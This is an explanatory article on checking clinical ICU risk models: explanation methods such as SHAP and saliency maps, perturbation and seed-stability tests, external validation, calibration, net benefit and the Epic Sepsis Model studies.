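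In the earlier LASSO example, the score was 0.30 × lactate, base deficit had a weight of zero, and the two variables had a correlation of 0.9. A patient with both values two standard deviations above average scores 0.60. From the base deficit alone, one would expect a lactate 1.8 standard deviations above average and a score of 0.54. By the original definition, lactate gets (0.60 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.33 and base deficit gets (0.54 + 0) / 2 = 0.27, so base deficit gets 45% of the credit although the model doesn't use it. The shortcut gives lactate 0.60 and base deficit 0, which correctly describes the model.

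Checking a neural network with values borrowed from other patients can create patients who cannot exist. If a patient has a systolic pressure of 80 mmHg and the software borrows a mean pressure of 95 from someone else, the mean is higher than the peak. The training data contained nothing like this, so the network's output could be almost anything, and the software includes that output in its average.

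The contribution assigned to each input also depends on the comparison group. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee show that it is the input's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the group's average. A lactate of 3 mmol/L therefore appears to raise the risk if the group's average is 2, and to lower it if the group consists of patients in shock with an average of 5, even though the prediction is the same.

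The most harmful mistake is to read a SHAP contribution as a cause. SHAP would have given asthma a negative contribution in the pneumonia model, which describes the model accurately but would be dangerous to take as a description of the disease. The *Critical Care* article *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* argues that explained models help staff concentrate on modifiable factors, but a contribution of +8 points from noradrenaline does not mean that a lower dose would cut the risk by 8 points.

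### Does the explanation depend on the model?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that any explanation method should pass in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the weight test, they replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared its saliency maps before and after. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network could only guess on new images, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

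When researchers randomised a network's weights, the saliency maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. Other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the signs of the contributions no longer had any relation to the original ones. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures much like some of the maps, so someone judging by eye could have mistaken those pictures for evidence of what the network had learned.

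All of these experiments used images, but the cause applies to ICU data too. A contribution is roughly a weight times a deviation from the average, so an extreme value tends to get a long bar in the chart whatever the weight is. Suppose a linear model has three inputs and random, normally distributed weights. If a patient's lactate is four standard deviations above average and the other two values are one above, lactate has the longest bar about 78% of the time. A doctor would find that chart convincing, but the bar points the wrong way half the time, so a test should compare signed contributions and not just their sizes.

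*Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) applies the weight test to networks for time series, which are closer to ICU records. It also cites a 2021 finding by Yona and Greenfeld that the test's outcome depends on the data distribution, so the test should not be the only basis for choosing an explanation method. An explanation that passes the test depends on the model, but the model itself may still be bad.

### Changing one input at a time

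A more direct check is to change one input in a patient's record and see whether the predicted risk changes sensibly. Pias and colleagues did this on a large scale with models trained on MIMIC-III. They took records of survivors whose vital signs were all healthy and varied one or several vital signs across their whole observed range, leaving the rest unchanged. The models included a logistic regression and two versions of an LSTM, a network that reads a time series step by step. The channel-wise version processes each variable separately before combining them.

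| Critical cases recognised | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign abnormal | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several vital signs abnormal | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |

The curves are more informative than the totals. The channel-wise LSTM's predicted risk hardly changed as oxygen saturation fell, and very fast breathing raised it only to about 5%, below the alarm threshold of 22%. Of the three models, only the plain LSTM predicted a higher risk at both very low and very high systolic pressure. Logistic regression responded to low oxygen but never to both ends of any vital sign's range, and its predicted risk fell in every case when six vital signs were critically high together. Rebalancing the training data by adding more deaths or weighting them more heavily did not solve the problem.

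Pias and colleagues conclude that the models have dangerous blind spots and miss 66% of the critical cases. That figure probably overstates the problem, because they labelled nearly all the cases by a rule that counted any patient with persistently critical values as a death, and someone whose only abnormality is a high glucose may well survive. Some cases are also hardly possible. One of their examples of an error is a patient who speaks normally but does not open the eyes or move at all, and the network had no such patients to learn from.

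The channel-wise LSTM predicted a 1% risk of death for a patient who was awake and talking but had no movement response, and a 58% risk for the same patient with some movement. There is no physiological reason for the less injured patient to be so much more likely to die.

A hospital can run a smaller and fairer version of the test:

1. Choose several dozen real patients, including some with moderate and high predicted risks.
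2. Ask clinicians which range of each input is possible given the patient's other values, and which way the risk should move.
3. Move linked inputs together. If the mean pressure drops from 75 to 55 mmHg, the systolic and diastolic pressures have to drop as well.
4. Change the last few hours of the record gradually, because a sudden jump looks like a measurement error.
5. List every curve that is flat or runs in the wrong direction, and look for a data error or a treatment effect behind it.

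### Retraining without the care-process inputs

A network can get a good AUROC by tracking what staff do rather than the patient's physiology. Developers can measure how much it depends on staff actions by removing the inputs that record them, retraining the model and comparing the results on the same test patients. If the AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.85, the model hardly needed those inputs. If it falls to 0.74, much of its apparent skill came from the staff's suspicions, which their actions reflected. Blanking the inputs in the finished network doesn't replace retraining, because the network wasn't trained with those inputs blank and can't learn to rely more on the others.

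Several inputs can reveal when measurements were taken, and all of them need to be removed. The benchmark that Pias and colleagues used gives the networks a flag for every hour showing whether a value was measured or filled in. Their logistic regression used the number of measurements as a predictor. Deleting the flags is not enough if the software fills gaps with the last known value, as it did here. A temperature that stays at exactly 37.2 °C for six hours shows that nobody took a new reading, and a network can learn that pattern.

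### Comparing the network with a logistic regression

Comparing the network with a logistic regression on the same inputs shows whether its complexity improves prediction. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) built five kinds of model to predict deep vein thrombosis from six predictors in 6,087 patients with leg symptoms, 1,146 of whom had a clot. The neural network, an ordinary logistic regression and a penalised one all had an AUROC of 0.84. Their predicted risks were also fairly similar, but they put some patients near the treatment threshold on different sides of it.

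If the network predicts no better than the regression, the regression is the safer choice, since anyone can read its weights. If the network is better, developers should look at the patients for whom the two models' predictions differ most. A clinician can read 30 charts in an afternoon and judge whether the network has learned a real relationship, such as lactate mattering only when blood pressure is low. The regression doesn't always make more physiological sense than the network, as the tests with several abnormal vital signs showed.

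### Retraining from other random seeds

Training a neural network starts from random weights and goes through the patients in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Changing the seed produces a different network from the same data, often with the same AUROC but different predicted risks for individual patients.

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured how much a patient's predicted risk varies between copies of the same model. They trained each model 100 times and tested all the copies on the same 10,000 cases. For each patient, they calculated the range that held the middle 95% of the predicted risks, and the decision flip rate, which is the share of pairs of copies that disagree about whether the patient is above the alarm threshold. The highest possible flip rate is about 50%, when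 half the copies raise an alarm and half don't.

The detailed figures come from simulated patients, whose true risk is known. The table covers patients with a true risk of 40–50%, just below the threshold of about 53%. Each cell gives the width of the range in percentage points, then the flip rate.

| What changed between copies | Logistic regression | Network with 281 parameters | Network with 33,841 parameters |
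|---|---|---|---|
| Different 500 training patients | 26, 30% | 39, 37% | 49, 40% |
| Same 500 patients, different seed | 0, 0% | 11, 8% | 14, 6% |
| Different 5,000 training patients | 8, 10% | 13, 14% | 15, 16% |
| Same 5,000 patients, different seed | 0, 0% | 7, 5% | 9, 7% |

All three had nearly the same accuracy, 73% to 74%. So with 500 training patients, the larger network could give someone with a true risk of 45% almost any prediction between 20% and 70%, and the usual performance figures would not reveal the error.

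In Miller and Blume's experiments, the seed produced less than a third of the variation that new training patients did with 500 patients, and a little over half with 5,000. These results are weaker than their conclusion that the seed alone can cause about as much instability as a new set of training patients. The seed also affected logistic regression when they trained it with the same kind of randomised procedure. With 5,000 patients its range was 10.5 points, wider than for either network. The zeros in the table are for a regression fitted with a deterministic method.

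The experiment was repeated with data from GUSTO-I, a trial in heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. The networks were again less stable than logistic regression, mostly for high-risk patients. Since the decision threshold was also about 7%, these patients stayed above it and their classification rarely changed. Neither dataset comes from an ICU, and ICU models often train on tens of thousands of patients, so the effect may be smaller there.

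Developers can count the patients whose alarms depend on the random seed by training copies of the model that differ only in seed. Suppose they apply 20 copies to 1,000 patients. All 20 raise an alarm for 140 patients, none does for 800, and the copies disagree about 60. Those 60 are only 6% of all patients but 30% of the 200 who could get an alarm. Averaging the predictions of many copies reduces the effect of the seed, although it can't make up for too few training patients. The developers should also recalculate the explanations for each copy. If lactate ranks as the most important input in one copy and age in another, the ranking partly reflects the seed.

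### What clinicians do with explanations

Clinicians can interpret SHAP values. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians the screen of a sepsis test authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with real, anonymised cases. The clinicians interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments. They said in all 240 that the values improved their understanding of the result, and all 30 preferred the screen that included them. The study did not measure whether anyone made a better decision or noticed when the test was wrong.

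In another study, seven ICU clinicians used five patient cases to judge a dashboard explaining a model's predictions of blood concentrations of piperacillin, an antibiotic. The dashboard combined three kinds of explanation, and the clinicians gave it a median score of seven out of ten for completeness. They most liked the ceteris paribus profiles, which plot how the prediction changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed. These profiles chart the one-input test described above and have the same weakness when inputs are linked.

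In an online survey, 206 clinicians compared three ways of displaying SHAP values over time for a model that predicts the need for a breathing tube (AUROC 0.94). They rated a heatmap as the most useful. The survey covered comprehension and usefulness but included no observation of patient care.

Clark and colleagues asked seven ICU nurses and resident doctors in Bristol what they wanted from an explanation of a model's prediction. Their requests included trends instead of single values, and a brief summary with more detail on request. They also stressed what they learn by standing at the end of the bed and looking at the patient. An explanation can't include that, because it can only attribute the prediction to the model's own inputs.

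*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), is the only one of these studies to observe clinicians under something like working conditions. In a simulation suite, 19 ICU physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while they assessed six sepsis patients, each represented by a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart. They prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, saw an AI recommendation with four explanations, and could then change the doses. The researchers invented the recommendations, and two of the six were dangerously high or low.

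The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the increase was in fixations on the recommendation. The explanations averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, not a clear difference. Afterwards the physicians rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but those who rated an explanation highly had not looked at it more.

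The study is weak evidence that explanations don't help. With 19 physicians, it had too little power to detect a modest difference. More importantly, each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so a careful reader could not have found the error in them. The study does show that how useful physicians say explanations are is a poor guide to what they look at. A related simulation with 38 physicians, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, more directly tested how physicians responded to unsafe advice.

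Explanations may work better when a reader can check them. For chest X-rays, *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports that such explanations encourage readers to look at the image again. A SHAP bar for lactate gives a doctor much less to check, because the chart shows the lactate value but not how the model used it.

### Explanation or testing?

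Supporters of explanation argue that doctors can't take responsibility for advice they don't understand. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, which presents both sides, cites a survey in which 71% of ICU professionals doubted that AI could be used reliably in their decisions or were unsure. It adds that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, although the Act does not prescribe a particular explanation method.

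The best evidence for looking inside models is the errors people have found by doing so. One model built on MIMIC-III used a priest's visit as a strong predictor of imminent death. Some networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on the letter marking the patient's right side. Ordinary testing can miss such errors. For example, one model learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. It would have passed validation at any hospital that sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to the ICU, because its predictions there would have been correct.

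But the researchers who found these errors had plenty of time and whole datasets to examine. None of the examples shows a doctor at the bedside using an explanation to catch a wrong prediction.

Critics argue that post hoc explanations reassure people without establishing that the model is right. They can point to the saliency methods that failed the randomisation tests, and to an experiment with non-clinicians, described by Nagendran and colleagues, in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, whether good or poor. In another study, clinicians choosing antidepressants followed deliberately bad recommendations despite the explanations. On this view, a model should earn trust through trials, just as doctors prescribe paracetamol because trials have shown that it works, even though they don't fully understand how.

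The *Critical Care* article gives the Hypotension Prediction Index, which it describes as predicting and preventing low blood pressure during surgery, as an example of a model that needs no explanation. The example now supports only the narrower point that testing can reveal problems an explanation would miss. Later comparisons with a plain blood pressure reading showed that the index added little, and no explanation of its 23 features could have shown that. But Enevoldsen and Vistisen knew what to test only because they had studied how the developers chose their data, and the secret formula limited what anyone else could check.

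Explanations have helped developers find suspicious inputs, which they can then test by retraining the model. Studies of preference and comprehension can't show whether explanations also help a doctor who has a few minutes and one patient. Nagendran and colleagues suggest an experiment with six groups, in which physicians get safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none. If good explanations helped physicians reject unsafe advice without making them reject safe advice too, that would be much stronger evidence than a preference for one screen over another.

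## Does the model still work in another hospital, and are its alarms worth acting on?

A model can have stable predictors, pass a plausibility review and respond sensibly to changed inputs at the hospital that supplied its data, and still fail at another hospital. External validation tests for this. Researchers also need to check whether the alarms are worth acting on, because a model with a good AUROC may still raise seven alarms for every real event.

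### Why performance changes between hospitals

The AUROC depends on case mix, the range of patients a unit treats. Patients are easy to rank when their risks differ widely, as in a unit that admits everyone from routine heart surgery patients to those in septic shock. If all the patients are very ill, their risks are similar, and even a sound model ranks them less well. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that 104 cardiovascular disease models had a median AUROC of 0.76 in their development data and 0.64 in outside data. The outside patients came from clinical trials, which tend to enrol similar people. After the researchers adjusted for this, the median was 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the patients being more alike.

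Departments within a single hospital differ in the same way. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95.1% of clinical variables were significantly associated with sepsis in one hospital's emergency department, but only 37.7% were in its ICU. Part of that gap may be due to the different numbers of patients in each department. Lactate was the only variable associated with sepsis in all nine departments.

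The event rate can differ between hospitals for reasons the model doesn't measure. If 20% of patients die at the first hospital and 10% of apparently similar patients die at the second, the model will overstate the risk at the second, even if it ranks the patients perfectly.

What a predictor's output means depends on the hospital's measurement habits. One neural network detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, weight and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner model and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. The network had largely learned which patients the hospital sent to which scanner.

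Treatment policy has a similar effect. If one ICU starts noradrenaline at a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg and another waits until 60, patients on noradrenaline will usually be sicker at the second. A model trained at the first will therefore underestimate their risk.

A model's measured performance depends on how the outcome is defined, even in the same patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested one model on 198,494 hospital visits in the Boston area against three standard definitions of sepsis. The definition common in research gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89. The one used for US hospital quality reporting gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94, and the one used for national surveillance gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85. AUROCs from different hospitals are therefore hard to compare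 unless the hospitals used the same definition.

### How much accuracy models lose

The best estimate of how often intensive care models are tested at a new hospital comes from *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025). The paper covers 572 studies, published up to December 2023, of models that predict acute deterioration from routine ICU records. Only 84 (14.7%) tested the model at a hospital that had not supplied data for developing it, although the yearly share rose from 7% in 2018 to 24% a few years later.

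On average, the AUROC was 0.037 lower at the new hospital (credible interval 0.027 to 0.052), with changes ranging from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140. The loss exceeded 0.05 in 49.5% of cases, so the median loss was about 0.05. The average is probably lower because the statistical method gives less weight to small studies and extreme results.

A loss of 0.037 in AUROC may understate the problem. In a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, which Rockenschaub and colleagues cite, AUROCs fell by a similarly modest amount at a new hospital, but on a score that rewarded timely predictions, the models did worse there than making no predictions at all. Researchers who test their model elsewhere may also have built it with other hospitals in mind, in which case models never tested elsewhere would lose more.

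Of the 84 studies, 70 (83%) used MIMIC or eICU, the two public US databases, and 36 used nothing else. A paper can therefore report external validation when its model was developed at one Boston hospital and tested only at a group of other US hospitals.

#### Why one outside dataset is weak evidence

In *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 469 clinical models that had at least one external validation and found that a model's AUROC typically varies by about 0.05 between settings. A model that averages 0.70 may have an AUROC of 0.60 at one hospital and 0.80 at another. Further validations elsewhere would give a more precise estimate of the average, but they would not narrow this range for a hospital that has not yet tested the model.

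Testing a model on only one external dataset can be misleading. In *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026) report that one model for acute kidney injury had an AUROC of 0.72 in its development data, 0.58 in eICU and 0.80 in a Chinese hospital. Depending on which external dataset a team used, it could have concluded that the model performed much worse than in development or that it performed better.

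When the AUROC is much higher at a new hospital, the most likely reason is that the patients there are easier to rank. Rockenschaub and colleagues therefore recommend also training a model from scratch on the new hospital's data. Its AUROC gives a rough upper limit for the imported model. If the imported model scores 0.70 and the local one 0.71, the patients are hard to rank. If the local one scores 0.80, the imported model is missing something the local model learned.

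### Calibration in two numbers

To measure calibration, researchers usually fit a small regression at the new hospital, with the model's prediction as its only input:

ln(actual odds) = a + b × ln(predicted odds)

The odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk, a is the calibration intercept and b is the calibration slope. Perfect predictions give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. When the slope is 1, a negative intercept means the model overstates every patient's risk, and a positive intercept means the model understates it. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

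| Predicted risk | Actual risk if intercept is −0.7 and slope is 1 | Actual risk if intercept is 0 and slope is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 19% |
| 20% | 11% | 33% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 80% | 67% | 67% |

The slope of 0.5 is the more dangerous fault, because a patient with a predicted risk of only 5% has an actual risk of nearly one in five. Slopes this low occur in practice. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports an average slope of 0.50 for a model predicting death from COVID-19, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths predicted, and at a new hospital that number could be expected to fall anywhere from 23 to 189. The average AUROC was still a respectable 0.77.

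Researchers often don't assess calibration. Only two of the 13 kidney-injury studies that Bakhit and colleagues reviewed did so formally, and one of them found that the model overstated the risk.

### Recalibrating or retraining

A hospital can recalibrate a poorly calibrated model by correcting its output without changing its weights. The simplest correction changes only the intercept, and the next simplest also changes the slope. Both need few local patients because they estimate only one or two numbers. Isotonic regression replaces the straight line with a step function that never falls, so it can correct errors of almost any shape but needs more data. Recalibration hardly changes the AUROC, because changing the intercept or slope does not change the patients' ranking and isotonic regression can only create ties.

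If the ranking itself is poor, the hospital has to retrain the model by estimating its weights again from local records. The retrained model is a new model and needs its own validation.

De Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, tried both remedies on Pacmed Critical, a certified tool that estimates a patient's risk of returning to the ICU or dying within seven days of leaving it. The model combines many small decision trees. Its developers built it on records from a university hospital in Amsterdam, where its AUROC was 0.78. De Hond and colleagues tested it at a university hospital in Leiden, where patients were similar in age and vasopressor use. The Leiden data covered 10,052 admissions, and 577 patients (5.7%) returned or died.

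On Leiden patients from 2018 and 2019, the Amsterdam model had an AUROC of 0.72. Retraining it on Leiden patients from 2011 to 2015 raised the AUROC on the same test patients to 0.79, and adding more recent years to the training data did not raise it further. The final version also had an AUROC of 0.79, but its training data included the test years, so the result from the version trained only on earlier patients is better evidence.

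Retraining did not fix calibration. The retrained models' predicted risks were too extreme and, on average, too low. Isotonic regression corrected this, bringing the calibration slope to about 1 and the intercept to about 0. But such a correction can fit the patients used to estimate it almost by construction, so later patients are a better test of whether it holds.

The cause of the original drop is unclear. The two hospitals used different record systems and recorded some variables, such as coma scores, at different frequencies. Leiden performed more planned surgery. The Leiden team also added predictors for severity monitoring and the patient's specialty, so some of the improvement may come from the new predictors rather than from retraining.

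The overall AUROC mostly reflects surgical patients, who made up 79% of the Leiden admissions. The AUROC was 0.79 for surgical patients but 0.62 for internal medicine patients, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.79 for the latter. A medical ICU could not assume from these results that the tool would work for its own patients.

### How many patients a validation needs

The interval for internal medicine patients is wide because the group had few events. The usual rule of thumb is that a validation set should have at least 100 to 200. With 100 events and an event rate of 2%, the actual number of events could be 18% below or 21% above the prediction by chance alone, even if the model is perfectly calibrated on average. The interval around an AUROC of 0.80 would run from about 0.75 to 0.85, so a drop in AUROC as large as the typical one in the ICU review could go unnoticed.

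The following formula gives the number of patients needed to estimate average calibration:

n = (1 − p) / (p × SE²)

To estimate the ratio of observed to predicted events to within about 10%, the standard error of its logarithm must be 0.049. This requires about 20,700 patients and 414 events if the event rate is 2%, but only about 3,800 patients if it is 10%. Hourly assessments of the same patient don't count as separate patients, because they mostly repeat the same information.

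Estimating the calibration slope or net benefit may require a larger sample. Dutta and colleagues used a formal method that calculates the sample size needed for each measure separately, and the study must meet the largest of these.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a model makes 1,000 assessments in an ICU, and the event it predicts follows 2% of them. Its alarm has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The alarm goes off for 16 of the 20 assessments that precede an event, and falsely for 98 of the other 980. The unit therefore gets 114 alarms, of which 16 are true, a positive predictive value of 14%.

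Whether 14% is good enough depends on what staff do in response. Net benefit puts this into a formula:

net benefit = (true alarms / n) − (false alarms / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the clinician's threshold for acting. At a threshold of 10%, the harm of a false alarm is one ninth of the benefit of a true one, so the net benefit is 0.016 − 0.098 / 9 = 0.005. The alarm is then as useful as one that found 5 events per 1,000 assessments with no false alarms. At a threshold of 20%, the harm of a false alarm is a quarter of the benefit of a true one, and the net benefit is 0.016 − 0.098 / 4 = −0.009. Ignoring the alarm has a net benefit of 0, so a clinician with that threshold would do better to switch it off.

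The break-even threshold always equals the positive predictive value, here 14%, because acting on an alarm is worthwhile only if that value is higher than the risk at which the clinician would act. If the response is a nurse's visit to the bedside, a threshold of 5% may be reasonable, which would make this alarm useful. But 14% may be too low to justify giving a powerful antibiotic with serious side effects.

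The same alarm can be useful in one hospital and harmful in another, simply because the event is rarer there:

| Events per 1,000 assessments | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | −0.003 | −0.017 |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% | +0.005 | −0.009 |
| 60 | 48 | 94 | 34% | +0.038 | +0.025 |

The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, although they usually change with the case mix too.

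A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds and compares it with acting on every patient and acting on none. In *From Algorithm to Bedside*, Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) expect a decision curve in any serious paper on clinical prediction. The curve should also include any simpler score that staff could use instead.

In Leiden, de Hond and colleagues used a decision curve to compare the recalibrated Amsterdam model with the retrained one. At a 10% threshold, the net benefit was about 0.010 for the Amsterdam model and 0.015 for the retrained one. That difference is equivalent to correctly identifying five more patients per 1,000 discharges with no additional false alarms. Recalibration had corrected the Amsterdam model's predicted risks but couldn't improve how it ranked patients.

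### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known external validation in this field tested the Epic Sepsis Model, which was already running in hundreds of hospitals. Epic Systems, which supplies record software to more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018. It was a penalised logistic regression that repeatedly scored each inpatient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

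In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a popular sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of them with sepsis. The model had an AUROC of 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics.

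Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from how each defined sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

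A later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals helped to explain the poor performance. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis is probably harder to tell apart from other illness in such patients, which is a problem for using the model in an ICU.

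The other study tested how the model's accuracy depended on the timing of its predictions in 77,000 adults at Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 using predictions from the whole hospital stay and 0.62 using only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Using only those made before staff ordered a blood culture, it was 0.53, close to chance. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) reports that the researchers suspect the model was relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

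#### What the second version showed

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, uses decision trees instead of a regression, and hospitals can adjust it to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four US health systems. Dutta and colleagues used it in their comparison of sepsis definitions, after training it on about 250,000 local visits. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the standard version, without local adjustment, at three hospitals in the Boston area.

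| Study | Hospital visits | Local adjustment | AUROC per visit | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% | 1.9–10.3 h |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 82% | 11% | 3.4 h |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% | 2 h |

The new version of the model performed better than the old one when Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients. The old version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. At a sensitivity of 60%, its positive predictive value was 7% to 14%, compared with 13% to 26% for the new version.

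The new model also depends less on what doctors already suspect. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues likewise found no drop before culture or antibiotic orders under the research definition. They conclude that the model does not degrade before doctors recognise sepsis, but before the first lactate order its AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The area under the precision–recall curve rose in the same comparison, so the two analyses may cover different mixes of patients.

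To reach a sensitivity of 60%, the alert threshold had to be a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour and without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable at that point. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

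Of these studies, only Dutta and colleagues' reports a separate AUROC for the ICU. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in the ICU. Almost everyone in an ICU has abnormal vital signs, so the model has less to distinguish patients by. The decision curve showed a net benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms are assumed to matter little.

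### Late alarms and repeated alarms

An alarm must come early enough for staff to act on it. Lead time is the time from the first alarm to the event. Studies calculate it only for patients the model flagged before the event, so a model can have a long median lead time and still miss many cases. Studies should also measure it back from when clinicians recognise the problem. Measured that way, the median in Wong and colleagues' study ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

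A longer prediction window makes a model look better. When Wong and colleagues counted an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within 4 hours, staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts per case of sepsis. With a 12-hour window the number was 21 to 35, and with sepsis counted at any later point in the stay it was 4 to 8. But an alert gives a doctor little guidance on immediate care if the sepsis begins five days later.

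Models that recalculate risk every 15 minutes or every hour can also alert many times for the same patient. In a 20-bed ICU with hourly assessments, the 1,000 assessments in the worked example take 50 hours. The 114 alarms therefore work out to about 55 a day, whether they come from 50 patients or from five whose scores stay above the threshold.

Tuttle and colleagues showed how much the results depend on the method of counting. For the usual analysis per hospital stay, they took each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and each other patient's highest score over the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts per true one. This analysis ignores earlier alerts from sepsis patients. Patients without sepsis also stayed a median of only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so they had little time to set off false alerts.

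They then checked, every hour from two hours after admission, whether the highest score of the previous two hours predicted sepsis within the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts per true one. This hourly test is closer to what a nurse experiences. Its AUROC is also unusually low, since Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 with an eight-hour window and Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour one. The lack of local adjustment may explain some of the difference, and so may Tuttle and colleagues' decision to calculate the AUROC separately for each hour and average the results.

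Hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those remaining were false. Tuttle and colleagues found that the AUROC fell to 0.53, because an early false alert could mute a later true one. This result may understate how well muting works, since a team alerted nine hours before sepsis began may still be watching the patient closely. A validation study should therefore report the share of patients flagged, the number of alerts per bed per day, and the results with the muting rule the hospital plans to use.

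### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI ask

Readers can judge a validation only if the paper gives enough detail. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist of what authors should report about developing or testing a prediction model. It covers where and when the data came from, how the authors defined the predictors and the outcome, how they handled missing values, and how they decided on the sample size. It also covers calibration and discrimination, both with confidence intervals, performance in different groups of patients, and whether others can get the model and the code. Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues both followed it. A related checklist, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, covers studies with several hospitals.

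Following the checklist makes a paper complete, not a model good. PROBAST+AI, a 2025 update of the PROBAST checklist for design faults, has separate questions for development and for evaluation, in four domains. For the validation of a sepsis model in an ICU, they come down to questions like these:

| Domain | What a reader should ask | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Do the patients resemble those for whom the hospital will use the model? | The study leaves out patients who became septic in the first hour |
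| Predictors | Would staff have each value when the model runs, and do they measure it in the same way? | Antibiotic orders are among the inputs |
| Outcome | Does the definition match the one used in development, and is it independent of the predictors? | The researchers identified sepsis from billing codes |
| Analysis | Are there enough events, and did the researchers check calibration? | The paper gives only an AUROC |

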